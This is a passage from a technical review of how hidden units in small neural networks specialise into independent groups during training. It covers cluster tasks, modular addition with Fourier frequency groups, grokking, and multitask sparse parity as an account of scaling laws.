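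The theorem also assumes a stricter form of orthogonal separability. Let $\mu_s$ be the smallest cosine between two inputs from the same class, and let the cosine between inputs from different classes be at most $-\mu_d$. If all the inputs have the same length, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{\mu_d\,\mu_s^2}<2K-3.$$

The cosines between three classes can't all be below $-0.5$, so $\mu_d$ is at most 0.5. Any two inputs from the same class must then have a cosine above 0.82. Min and colleagues believe this condition is an artefact of their proof.

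The outcome was tested on images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average image made the data approximately orthogonally separable. In the trained network, the hidden units aligned with the three classes. Three principal components reproduced the hidden activity with an error of 0.2%, compared with 61% for the images themselves.

### XOR and four clusters

XOR fails the condition for orthogonal separability, so a ReLU network forms more groups. The four inputs are $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and the target is $+1$ if the coordinates are equal and $-1$ if they differ. The two inputs with a positive target are negatives of each other, so no unit can be active on both.

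With small weights, a unit's direction depends on the correlation between the target and its output. If the unit points at an angle $\theta$, this correlation is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(\cos\theta\,\sin\theta)\,\min(|\cos\theta|,|\sin\theta|).$$

It has two maxima, at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and two minima, at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Units with positive output weights move to one of the maxima, and those with negative output weights move to one of the minima. A unit pointing in any of these directions is active on exactly one of the four inputs, so the four groups no longer interact once they have formed. A linear unit would receive no pull, because the target is uncorrelated with both coordinates.

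In *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2024), Glasgow studied XOR in networks with many additional inputs. Reviewing earlier results in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues describe units in such tasks as specialising to the four clusters instead of spreading evenly over the two relevant dimensions. They also say that Glasgow's proof uses effectively independent units while the network is small.

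Alleman and colleagues varied how close their four-cluster task was to XOR. On XOR itself, units in both tanh and ReLU networks learned to distinguish between clusters with the same label. Once the labels became even slightly linearly separable, almost all the tanh units aligned with the axis that separates the labels. In ReLU networks, the share of units that distinguished between same-label clusters declined gradually as the labels became more separable. Noisier training inputs made the tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks. The activation function therefore matters most when a simpler division of the inputs would also solve the task.

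### Clusters with different rules

In the tasks so far, every input in a cluster has the same target. Abedsoltan and colleagues studied a harder case, in which each cluster has its own rule. A unit that specialises must detect both the cluster and the feature that matters within it.

Their main task has 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. The first 25 coordinates identify the cluster. For cluster $c$, coordinate $c$ has mean 1 and the other 24 have mean 0, all with standard deviation 0.125. The next 25 coordinates are standard Gaussian, and the target for cluster $c$ depends only on the $c$-th of these, through a quadratic, cubic, sine or tanh function that varies by cluster. The last 10 coordinates are irrelevant. The network has 4,096 hidden units, starts with small weights and receives no cluster labels.

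Let $\mu_c$ be the average input of cluster $c$, and let $v_c$ be the direction that determines its target. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The specialisation score of unit $j$ is

$$S_j=\max_c\frac{\sqrt{(w_j\cdot\mu_c)^2+(w_j\cdot v_c)^2}}{\|w_j\|}.$$

Abedsoltan and colleagues count a unit as specialised if $S_j$ is at least 0.9, which means a single cluster's two coordinates account for at least 81% of the unit's squared input weights.

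A second score measures whether the unit also responds mainly to that cluster. Interpretability researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. If unit $j$ is specialised to cluster $c$ and $h_j$ is its activity, its monosemanticity score is

$$M_j=\frac{E[h_j^2\mid\text{cluster }c]}{\sum_r E[h_j^2\mid\text{cluster }r]}.$$

A score of 1 means that the unit is active only on its own cluster. Equal activity on all 25 clusters gives 0.04.

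The scores cover only the units that contribute noticeably to the output. Abedsoltan and colleagues rank units by the product of the sizes of their input and output weights and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total. They call these units "active", which here doesn't mean active on a particular input or at a particular stage of training.

The four activations compared were ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU that still passes some gradient when its input is negative. A ReGLU unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. SwiGLU does the same with a smooth function similar to ReLU. A ReGLU or SwiGLU unit counts as specialised only if both sets of its input weights align with the same cluster.

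| Task | Activation | Active units | Specialised | Mean monosemanticity | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 clusters | ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.65 | 0.054 |
| | GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.44 | 0.023 |
| | ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.95 | 0.012 |
| | SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.67 | 0.005 |
| 50 clusters | ReLU | 3,332 | 22.2% | 0.97 | 0.030 |
| | GELU | 502 | 74.6% | 0.66 | 0.027 |
| | ReGLU | 399 | 75.3% | 0.99 | 0.011 |
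| | SwiGLU | 692 | 39.9% | 0.66 | 0.004 |

The monosemanticity column averages over specialised units only. In the first task, most active ReLU units are not specialised, and two thirds of them are below even a looser threshold of 0.7. The ReLU network still has more specialised units than the GELU network (about 610 compared with 335), but the GELU percentage is higher because far fewer GELU units are active.

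To check whether this specialisation could arise by chance, Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the direction of each active unit's weights. They did this separately within the coordinates that identify clusters and those that determine targets, and kept the total weight in each set fixed. In 5,000 randomisations of each trained network, the average share of specialised units never exceeded 0.00003%, so even the 15.7% for ReLU is far above chance.

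The second task in the table has 50 clusters in 40 dimensions. Only 20 dimensions identify the cluster and 20 determine the target, so neither the cluster averages nor the relevant directions can all be perpendicular to one another. The clusters are still well separated. Units still specialised, and the specialised ReLU units were now active almost only on their own clusters. In a further experiment where each target depended on three directions instead of one, 24% of active ReLU units and 95% of active ReGLU units specialised.

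A mean monosemanticity of 0.97 implies that specialised ReLU units from different clusters barely interact by the end of training. But more than three quarters of the active units in that network are not specialised, and these could still connect the groups. Abedsoltan and colleagues did not remove the units for one cluster or measure whether one group's weights affect another group's gradient, so they tested neither functional separability nor decoupling.

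One of their checks does show that units depend on one another. In the ReLU network for 25 clusters, they deleted the 217 units that did not count as active. These units accounted for only 0.1% of the total in the ranking, but deleting them raised the test error from 0.054 to 0.085. Refitting the remaining output weights brought the error back to 0.054, so the remaining units had adjusted to the small contributions of the deleted ones.

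### What the small-weight proof covers

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that units specialise early in training in a simpler version of the task. This version has $K$ clusters in $2K$ dimensions, and each cluster has one coordinate that identifies it and another that determines its target. All coordinates have unit variance, so the clusters overlap. Every cluster uses the same cubic function, $(t^3-3t)/\sqrt6$. The network has ReLU units without biases and is trained by gradient flow on the exact average loss. Each unit's input weight vector starts with length $\epsilon$ and a random direction, and every output weight starts at zero.

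Let $\omega$ be a unit's direction, and let $\Phi(\omega)=E[y\max(0,\omega\cdot x)]$ be the correlation between its activity and the target. If we write the unit's output weight as $a=\epsilon\sinh u$ and ignore the other units, then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\Phi(\omega),\qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt}=\tanh(u)\,\nabla\Phi(\omega),$$

where the gradient includes only changes of direction. The output weight first takes the sign of the unit's initial correlation with the target. The unit then turns to make that correlation stronger, upwards if it started positive and downwards if it started negative. Each unit climbs on its own.

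The result of this climb depends on the shape of $\Phi$. With $b_c=\omega\cdot\mu_c$, $\rho_c=\omega\cdot v_c$ and the standard normal density $\varphi$,

$$\Phi(\omega)=-\frac{1}{K\sqrt6}\sum_c b_c\,\varphi(b_c)\,\rho_c^3.$$

Because of the factor $\rho_c^3$, a unit can reach a higher correlation by concentrating its weights on one cluster. A unit that splits them equally between two clusters can reach only about 53% of that correlation. The best directions have a component of about 0.89 along one cluster's $v_c$ and 0.46 along its $\mu_c$, up to signs. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that almost every starting direction leads to one of these directions, and that each cluster is equally likely. For 25 clusters, 196 random units cover all of them with probability at least 99%.

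The proof extends the result to a full network by bounding the interaction between units. Over any fixed period, the weights remain of order $\epsilon$, so the output of a network with $m$ units is at most of order $m\epsilon^2$. With small enough starting weights, the units therefore follow their independent paths as closely as desired throughout that period. But the loss begins to fall only after a time that grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which exceeds any fixed period when $\epsilon$ is small enough. The theorem therefore describes units that have specialised to a cluster while the network's output is still negligible, and it doesn't determine whether they stay specialised to that cluster as they grow.

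At this stage, the units are also far from monosemantic. For 25 clusters, the best directions give a monosemanticity score of about 0.08 or 0.02, depending on the sign of the component along $\mu_c$, compared with 0.04 for equal activity on all clusters. The units' weights have specialised, but the units are active on every cluster, so they will interact when their outputs become large. The high monosemanticity in the experiments must come from something outside the theorem, such as the trained biases, the narrower clusters or later training.

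The result also depends on the cubic target. A linear target replaces $\rho_c^3$ with $\rho_c$ in the calculation, and a quadratic target replaces it with $\rho_c^2$. For a fixed total of squared weights, the sum of the $\rho_c$ is largest when a unit spreads its weights evenly over all the clusters, while the sum of the $\rho_c^2$ is the same however the unit divides them. Sine and tanh are approximately linear near zero, so in clusters with those targets the early pull should favour a direction that the clusters share, much like the common direction in student networks.

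In the experiment with 25 clusters, 18 had a quadratic, sine or tanh target. The early climb towards the target is therefore unlikely to explain all the specialisation in the trained networks. It may also be one reason so many active ReLU units did not specialise, although nobody has tested this.

### Does specialisation help the network learn?

Abedsoltan and colleagues compared these networks with methods that can't assign different features to different clusters, mainly the Recursive Feature Machine. This method learns how much each input direction matters but applies the same weighting to every input. It performed about as well as the networks when the data had one or two clusters. With more clusters, its advantage over a method that learns no features shrank, and the networks outperformed both.

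They also used the true cluster labels to fit a separate predictor to each cluster. With enough data, the networks, which had received no cluster labels, outperformed separate predictors that learned no features and came close to separate Recursive Feature Machines.

In another test, they grouped inputs by the activity pattern each input produced in a trained ReLU network, and fitted a separate predictor to each group. This worked nearly as well as using the true labels. The network's activity therefore contains the cluster structure, but the test uses the whole pattern and would work even if each unit responded to several clusters.

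Across activations, more specialisation did not go with lower test error. With 50 clusters, the SwiGLU network had the lowest test error, 0.004, but only 40% of its active units specialised and their mean monosemanticity was 0.66. Specialised ReLU units were almost perfectly monosemantic, yet the ReLU network had the highest error. The activations also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of specialisation.

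A second theorem shows the role of specialisation more clearly. It concerns the network that best fits the training data under a limit on the size of its weights. This network's error approaches zero as the number of clusters $K$ grows, provided the number of examples grows at least as fast as $K^7$. For the Recursive Feature Machine, no fixed power of $K$ gives enough examples, even with perfect knowledge of which directions matter on average. That average treats all the relevant directions alike and doesn't record which one belongs to which cluster.

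This theorem assumes that the network finds the best fit, so it does not show that gradient descent would find it. Abedsoltan and colleagues cite a contrary result by Kawata and colleagues (2025) for a related task. Under that paper's assumptions, a network with separate experts and a learned router finds the clusters, while an ordinary network with comparable resources does not.

The proof of the second theorem constructs a network with a group of units for each cluster. Most of the units come in pairs, and both members of a pair may be active on other clusters, where their outputs cancel exactly. Deleting a whole group therefore affects only its own cluster, but deleting one member of a pair would disrupt other clusters as well. So a group can be functionally separable even when its individual units are neither separable nor monosemantic.

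## Modular addition: units grouped by frequency

In modular addition, the components are frequencies, and every group of hidden units contributes to the answer for every input. In the cluster tasks, by contrast, a group could handle some of the inputs and switch off on the rest.

### Addition on a circle

The task is to compute $(x+y)\bmod p$, the remainder after dividing the sum of two whole numbers by $p$. With $p=23$, the sum of 17 and 9 is 26, so the answer is 3, as on a clock with 23 hours. Each number can be anything from 0 to 22, so there are 529 possible pairs.

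The network receives each number as a list of 23 entries, with a 1 at the number's position and 0s elsewhere. Row $w_i$ of the first weight matrix therefore holds one weight per number, and unit $i$ computes $s(w_i[x]+w_i[y])$. Its output vector $a_i$ also has 23 entries, one for each possible answer.

Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 cosine waves:

$$w_i[j]=\text{constant}+\sum_{k=1}^{11}\alpha_k\cos(\omega_k j+\varphi_k),\qquad \omega_k=\frac{2\pi k}{23}.$$

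Wave $k$ completes $k$ cycles as $j$ goes once round the clock. Its magnitude is $\alpha_k$, and its phase $\varphi_k$ shifts it sideways. This decomposition is the discrete Fourier transform of the row. It loses no information, since the 11 magnitudes, 11 phases and one constant make 23 numbers, as many as the row has. Here, a unit specialises when a single frequency accounts for nearly all of its weights, and a group contains all the units with the same frequency.

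Researchers found these waves in trained networks in 2023. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that small transformers add numbers by turning them into rotations around a circle, and confirmed this by removing individual Fourier components. Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gave a formula for weights that let a network with one hidden layer and squared activations solve the task with 100% accuracy, and found that ordinary training approximately reaches these weights.

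*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that explains why such weights are a good solution. The theorem applies to networks with squared activations and at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units, or 88 for $p=23$. When the total size of the weights is limited, any network with the largest possible margin between the correct answer and its closest competitor has two properties. Each unit has a single frequency, and each frequency has at least one unit. The theorem does not establish whether the groups learn independently during training.

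A network doesn't need every frequency to solve the task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers typically use three to eight, while ordinary networks with one hidden layer use all of the roughly $p/2$ frequencies.

### What the trained units look like

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang, Chen and Yang trained 512 ReLU units on all 529 pairs with cross-entropy loss. They used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, without weight decay. After training, a single cosine fitted each unit's input weights almost perfectly, and another cosine of the same frequency fitted its output weights:

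$$w_i[j]\approx\alpha\cos(\omega_k j+\varphi),\qquad a_i[j]\approx\beta\cos(\omega_k j+\psi).$$

Each of the 11 frequencies had roughly the same number of units. The output phase $\psi$ was twice the input phase $\varphi$ in every unit, a pattern called phase alignment. Within each group, the input phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, and the magnitudes were similar across units.

He and colleagues then replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|z|$, $z^2$ and $z^4$, but fell to about chance (4%) with $z$ and $z^3$. A ReLU is half of $z$ plus half of $|z|$. Because the phases are evenly spread, the $z$ parts cancel across the group and only the $|z|$ parts matter. This is why they use the simpler function $s(z)=z^2$ in the theory.

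### How a group cancels its units' errors

A single unit can't give the right answer by itself. Its output is a fixed vector $a_i$ scaled by an amount that depends on the input, so the same answer gets the highest score for every input.

With a squared activation and aligned phases, unit $i$ adds the following to the score of answer $j$:

$$\alpha^2\beta\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega_k(x-y)}{2}\Big)\Big[\underbrace{\cos(\omega_k(x+y-j))}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{2\cos(\omega_k j+2\varphi)+\cos(\omega_k(x+y+j)+4\varphi)}_{\text{noise}}\Big].$$

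The signal is largest when $j$ is the correct answer, and it doesn't depend on the unit's phase. The noise terms do, so they cancel when we add up units whose phases are evenly spread. Three units are enough. Suppose they all have frequency 1 and the network must add 3 and 7:

| Input phase | Where the unit's output peaks | Relative activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.08 |
| 120° | 7.7 | 1.80 |
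| 240° | 15.3 | 1.11 |

None of the three outputs peaks at 10, but their sum does.

That peak is very broad. At frequency 1, 9 and 11 score 96% as high as 10. Adding the other frequencies sharpens the peak, because the waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. If the groups are perfectly balanced, the relative scores in this example are 10.5 for the correct answer, 4.75 for 6 and 14, and $-1$ for all the others.

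The two smaller peaks, at $2x$ and $2y$, come from the factor $\cos^2(\omega_k(x-y)/2)$, which is the same for every unit in a group, so summing over the group can't cancel it. For frequency 1 and inputs 11 apart, this factor is only 0.005, so that group contributes almost nothing and the answer must come from the other groups.

In this idealised network, deleting the frequency-1 group removes frequency 1 from the scores and leaves the other frequencies unchanged, so the groups are functionally separable in that sense. But the deletion doesn't selectively damage one kind of input. For the inputs 3 and 7, it lowers the relative score of the correct answer from 10.5 to 9.0, still far above the next highest. He and colleagues measured a related effect by constructing networks of 128 units with fixed magnitudes and different numbers of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency,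 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11.

### The early equations

The gradient shows why the output phase comes to equal twice the input phase. Assume that the weights are small, the activation is squared and the network trains by gradient flow on the full dataset, with the loss summed over all pairs. The softmax then gives every answer a probability of about $1/p$. Dropping the index $i$, the output weights obey

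$$\frac{da[j]}{dt}\approx\sum_{x+y=j}(w[x]+w[y])^2-\frac1p\sum_{\text{all }x,y}(w[x]+w[y])^2,$$

where $x+y=j$ means modulo $p$.

Suppose the unit has one frequency, so that $w[x]=\alpha\cos(\omega x+\varphi)$. The first sum is $p\alpha^2(1+\cos(\omega j+2\varphi))$ and the second term is $p\alpha^2$. Their difference is a cosine with phase $2\varphi$, and it pulls the output vector towards that phase. The same calculation for the input weights gives

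$$\frac{dw[j]}{dt}\approx2p\alpha\beta\cos(\omega j+\psi-\varphi),$$

which pulls the input phase towards $\psi-\varphi$. Both phases stop turning when $\psi=2\varphi$.

Let $D=2\varphi-\psi$ be the phase mismatch. Separating the changes in size from the changes in phase gives

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx2p\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad\frac{dD}{dt}\approx-p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D.$$

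(He and colleagues sometimes print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the equations for the two phases imply a plus.) Under the last equation, $D$ moves towards zero from any starting value except exactly 180 degrees. Both magnitudes grow when the mismatch is below 90 degrees and shrink when it is above.

For example, take two frequencies with $p=23$ and both magnitudes at 0.02, one with a mismatch of 0.2 radians and the other with a mismatch of 2.0:

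| | $D=0.2$ | $D=2.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rate of change of $\beta$ | $+0.0090$ | $-0.0038$ |
| Initial rate of change of $D$ | $-0.46$ | $-2.09$ |
| $\beta$ at $t=1.14$ | 0.100 | 0.032 |

The badly aligned frequency soon turns far enough to start growing, and its output magnitude never falls below 0.0196. But growth is faster than exponential, as in the earlier model of quadratic units, so even this short delay leaves the frequency far behind.

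### Two kinds of independence

These equations contain no other units and no other frequencies. The two omissions have different causes, and either can fail without the other.

Units are independent because the softmax is still nearly uniform, as it is for any classifier with tiny starting weights. If all 512 units start with one frequency each and magnitudes of 0.02, the proof bounds each answer's probability to within about 3% of $1/23$. Because the bound depends on the product of three weights, doubling all the magnitudes raises the limit to about 30%, so the independence can end well before the network has learned the task.

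Frequencies within a unit evolve independently because cosine waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, meaning that their product sums to zero over a complete set of $p$ numbers. The products that would link frequency 3 to frequency 7, for example, therefore vanish from the gradient. Modes in linear networks are independent in a similar way, but here several components evolve separately inside one unit.

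Removing some of the training pairs makes the frequencies within a unit affect each other, because the sums over products of waves no longer vanish exactly. The units still learn independently of each other while the network's output is small.

Replacing the squared activation with a ReLU also mixes frequencies. A ReLU unit with frequency $k$ receives weaker pushes towards multiples of $k$. In the input weights, these are the odd multiples. The push towards $3k$ is about one ninth as strong as the push towards $k$, and the push towards $5k$ is about one twenty-fifth as strong. On a clock with 23 hours, for example, a unit with frequency 7 is pushed towards frequency 21, which is the same wave as frequency 2 and belongs to another group.

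### How a unit gets its frequency

Random starting weights contain all 11 frequencies. He et al. describe training as a lottery in which each frequency in a unit starts with a random magnitude and mismatch. If the magnitudes are equal, the frequency whose mismatch is closest to zero, in either direction around the circle, wins. If they differ, a larger magnitude also helps a frequency win.

The frequencies grow without affecting one another, at least in the early equations. One comes to dominate because it reaches the stage of very fast growth sooner, so the others remain small in comparison. According to a corollary in the paper, this takes a time of roughly $\log p/(p\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the starting magnitude. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen this time in proportion to $1/\kappa$, instead of the $\log(1/\kappa)$ typical of ReLU units.

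The paper concludes that the random starting weights entirely determine the trained network, which is true of any training procedure that adds no randomness of its own. The more informative result is that we can predict a unit's frequency from its own starting weights, without knowing anything about the other units.

The network can therefore also cover all the frequencies without coordination between units. If each of 11 frequencies is equally likely to win in a unit, it takes 33 units on average to include them all. With 512 units, the probability that at least one frequency is missing is about $10^{-20}$, and a typical group has 46 or 47 units.

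Chance also explains much of the spread of phases within a group. He and colleagues prove that if the starting phases are uniformly random, the aligned phases are also uniformly distributed in the limit of infinitely many units. Averaging over a group of 47 random phases would typically reduce each noise term to about 15% of its size in a single unit. The remaining noise can't shrink further under the early equations, because that would require each unit to respond to the phases of the others.

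### What the theorems cover

The main theorems assume that each unit starts with a single frequency, chosen at random, and with equal input and output magnitudes. They show that the other frequencies stay negligible and that the phases align. The result about the winning frequency allows many frequencies in each unit, but assumes they all start with the same magnitude. It holds with high probability.

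These results all concern an initial stage of training, in which the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. The phases can align closely during this stage because the conservation law limits how much the weights grow for a given reduction in mismatch. But the stage ends before the network solves the task, and the proofs don't cover the later training that produces a balanced, accurate network.

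The theory also uses a different activation and training method from the main experiment. He and colleagues found that training with squared activations is often unstable, because a few units with well-aligned starting phases grow much faster than the others and dominate the output. The ReLU network learned more evenly. When they started each ReLU unit with a single frequency, the phases aligned as predicted, but this took about 8,000 steps, compared with about 5,000 with squared activations.

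### From independent to interacting units

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides later training into three stages: lazy, independent and interactive. The analysis uses squared loss and gives each unit separate weights for the two input numbers. It subtracts the average over examples from both the targets and the outputs, so constant offsets don't matter.

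In the lazy stage, the output weights change while the input weights stay close to their random starting values. With enough hidden units, the random activities are varied enough for the output weights to fit the training pairs. An exact fit would make the residual zero, and the input weights would then receive no gradient from the training error. Weight decay prevents an exact fit, and the small residual that remains gives the input weights a useful gradient.

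Let $h_j$ list unit $j$'s activity on every training pair, and let $Y$ hold the correct answers with their averages subtracted. In the independent stage, the gradient with respect to unit $j$'s activity is proportional to $YY^{\top}h_j$. No other unit appears in this expression. Each unit climbs its own function,

$$\mathcal E(w)=\tfrac12\,\|Y^{\top}s(Xw)\|^2,$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs and the length of $w$ stays fixed. This function is large when the unit's activity differs strongly between correct answers.

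For modular addition with squared activations, odd $p$ and all pairs in the training set, Tian proves that every local maximum of $\mathcal E$ has a single frequency. The maxima are all equally high, so the data don't favour one frequency over another, and a unit's starting weights determine which one it learns, as in the lottery.

The units can be independent here even though the network's output is no longer small. In Tian's formula, they affect each other through the matrix

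$$B=(H^{\top}H+\eta I)^{-1},$$

where the columns of $H$ are the units' activities with their averages subtracted and $\eta$ is the strength of weight decay. If the activities are uncorrelated and equally strong, $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the units don't interact. Wide layers with random weights approximately satisfy this condition. In an experiment with $p=71$ and 2,048 units, $H^{\top}H$ stayed diagonal to within 8% throughout training. That supports the approximation, although many small correlations could still add up to a noticeable effect on one unit.

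As the units learn, their activities can become correlated. Tian proves two effects of the resulting interaction:

- Units with similar activities push each other apart, once the contributions of all the other units have been taken into account.
- When the hidden layer has learned only some of the frequencies, the function that the units climb changes, and its only local maxima are at the missing frequencies.

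The second effect gives the network another way to cover all the frequencies. Chance is enough in a wide layer but may leave gaps in a narrow one. Units that haven't settled can fill those gaps because the learned frequencies no longer attract them. Their specialisation then depends on what other units have learned, unlike in the early lottery.

This interaction mainly affects units that still contain several frequencies. If two squared units contain only one frequency each, the frequencies differ, and the training set is complete, then the units' output vectors are perpendicular and their activities are uncorrelated after subtracting the averages. Both interaction terms between them are therefore zero under Tian's loss. As with aligned modes in a linear network, this holds only while the units remain at those frequencies.

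Under cross-entropy, which He and colleagues used, settled groups affect each other through the softmax. The two accounts leave open the order in which groups grow, though Alternating Gradient Flows describes a case where they become active one after another. Neither account directly measures how one frequency group influences another in a trained network (a later section describes an experiment on the Hessian for this task).

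An optimiser can also make units interact. Muon replaces the gradient of a whole weight matrix with a version in which all its independent directions have equal strength. If many units are moving in one direction, this weakens that direction and strengthens less common ones. In a simplified model that trains units one after another, Tian proves that Muon needs fewer units than independent learning to cover all the local maxima. In the most favourable limit, it needs about one unit per maximum, so 11 equally likely maxima would need about 11 units instead of 33.

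### Grokking

A network trained on only some of the pairs can fit all of them long before it gives correct answers for the rest. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic (recounted in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, 2026). *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) finds that networks trained on modular multiplication and on sums of many terms also reach weights close to known Fourier-based solutions when they grok.

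He and colleagues produced it with $p=23$ by training on 75% of the pairs, or about 397, with a weight decay of 2.0. They divide the run into three stages:

| Training steps | Accuracy on the remaining pairs | Main change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 2,200 | Reaches about 70% | One frequency begins to dominate each unit, but others remain |
| About 2,200 to 10,000 | Rises to about 95% | The other frequencies shrink while total weight size still grows |
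| After about 10,000 | Approaches 100% | Total weight size slowly falls |

Training accuracy was already 100% at the end of the first stage. Accuracy on the remaining pairs was 70%, but this doesn't show that the network had learned to add. Each unit uses the same weights for both numbers, so the network gives $(x,y)$ and $(y,x)$ the same answer, and about 72% of the remaining pairs had their mirror image in the training set. The network was wrong on every pair that hadn't appeared there in either order.

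By step 1,000, the network had fitted the training pairs that appeared in both orders, but its accuracy on those that appeared in only one order had fallen to zero. It fitted these pairs by about step 2,200.

With some pairs missing from the training set, the waves are no longer exactly perpendicular over it, which disturbs the competition between frequencies. He and colleagues attribute the later improvement to weight decay, which removes the weaker frequencies. Weight decay alone can't select a frequency, because it shrinks all of them in the same proportion. The loss gradient must also rebuild the dominant frequency faster than the others, which is plausible given how growth depends on magnitude in the early equations. Weight decay adds no interaction between units, because it shrinks each weight independently. But the loss gradient depends on the whole network by this point, so independent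 learning alone doesn't produce the clean groups at the end.

Tian trained a network on 40% of the pairs for $p=71$, and it grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero. However, *Grokking modular arithmetic* reported grokking without weight decay. Tian attributes this to a large initial learning rate giving the input weights a strong enough signal before the output weights fit the data.

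In Tian's account, the hidden units are still essentially random during the lazy stage, when the network fits the training pairs. But in the run with $p=23$, each unit already had a rough dominant frequency by the time training accuracy reached 100%. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues found that in transformers the structured solution grew gradually before the network removed the components that had memorised the training pairs. How much structure the hidden units have when training accuracy reaches 100% may depend on the starting weights and the learning rate, since both affect how soon the input weights begin to learn.

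Tian proves that a random sample of order $p\log p$ training pairs is enough to preserve the single-frequency maxima, and in experiments the boundary between success and failure closely followed this prediction. With too few pairs, the function that each unit climbs can also have maxima where the unit only memorises examples. Near the boundary, both kinds of maxima can exist, and the learning rate can determine which kind the units reach. With $p=127$ and 20% of the pairs, units learned single frequencies at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised examples at 0.005. In such cases, units can learn independently and still fail to form frequency groups.

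## Many independent skills in one network

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed a task with hundreds of components, which they call subtasks or skills. Each input requires exactly one skill, whereas in modular addition every frequency group contributes to every answer. The skills can't conflict in the data, so any interaction between them must come from the network or the training method.

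### Multitask sparse parity

In this task, called multitask sparse parity, each input is a string of bits. The first few are control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and its position indicates a skill. The remaining bits, called task bits, are random. Each skill has its own short list of task bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits on the indicated skill's list, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

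Suppose there are three skills and six task bits, and skill 2 uses task bits 1, 4 and 5. In the input 010 100110, the second control bit is 1, so skill 2 applies. Its three task bits are all 1, so the answer is 1.

Parity is hard to learn gradually because knowing only some of the relevant bits gives no information about the answer. A network that uses only two of the three bits does no better than guessing.

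Some skills occur more often than others. Skill $k$ occurs with frequency $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is positive. With $\alpha=0.4$, the first skill appears 2.6 times as often as the second and 25 times as often as the tenth.

In their main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used 500 skills, each depending on three of 100 task bits. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer using Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. The loss on each skill stayed on a plateau and then dropped. More frequent skills generally dropped earlier, and the total loss fell smoothly.

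### One equation per skill

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with a model that has the skills built in. For each skill $k$ it contains a fixed function $g_k(x)$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the parity if the input names skill $k$, and 0 if it names another skill. The model's output is

$$f(x)=\sum_k a_kb_k\,g_k(x),$$

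and the target is the same sum with every product $a_kb_k$ replaced by a constant $S$. Training only has to adjust the two numbers $a_k$ and $b_k$ for each skill, which play the part of weights in two layers.

At most one $g_k$ is nonzero on any input, so the squared loss splits into separate pieces. Writing $u_k=a_kb_k$ for the strength of skill $k$,

$$L=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k(S-u_k)^2,\qquad \frac{du_k}{dt}=2p_k\,u_k(S-u_k),$$

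where the second equation assumes that $a_k$ and $b_k$ start equal. This is the logistic equation for modes in a linear network, except that a skill's frequency now multiplies its speed. The skills are exactly decoupled.

A skill that starts at strength $u_0$ reaches half strength at $t=\frac{1}{2p_kS}\ln\big(\frac{S}{u_0}-1\big)$. With $S=1$ and $u_0=0.001$, a skill of frequency 0.5 reaches it at $t=6.9$ and a skill of frequency 0.05 at $t=69$. Nam and colleagues write the learning rate $\eta$ as a separate factor and count training steps $T$, so $t=\eta T$. At a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to about 690 and 6,900 steps.

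By $t=13.8$, the common skill is 99.9% complete and the rare one is at 0.4%. As with linear modes, this sequence involves no interaction.

### From separate steps to a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues proposed that something similar explains neural scaling laws, in which the loss of large networks falls as a smooth power law with more training, data or parameters. Their "quantization hypothesis" is that what a network learns divides into discrete units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks, that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which the quanta are needed to predict the data follow a power law.

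The smooth curve then follows from two small calculations, which Nam and colleagues set out. Once the model has learned the first $k$ skills, the remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others, so learning one more skill lowers the loss by a fraction of about $\alpha/k$. Skill $k$ arrives at a time proportional to $1/p_k$, or $k^{\alpha+1}$, so the wait for the next skill adds a fraction of about $(\alpha+1)/k$ to the elapsed time. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $k=100$, the loss falls by 0.4% while the elapsed time grows by 1.4%. The ratio is the same for every large $k$, which gives

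$$L\propto t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)},$$

or about $t^{-0.29}$ in this example. Only the first few steps are large enough to see.

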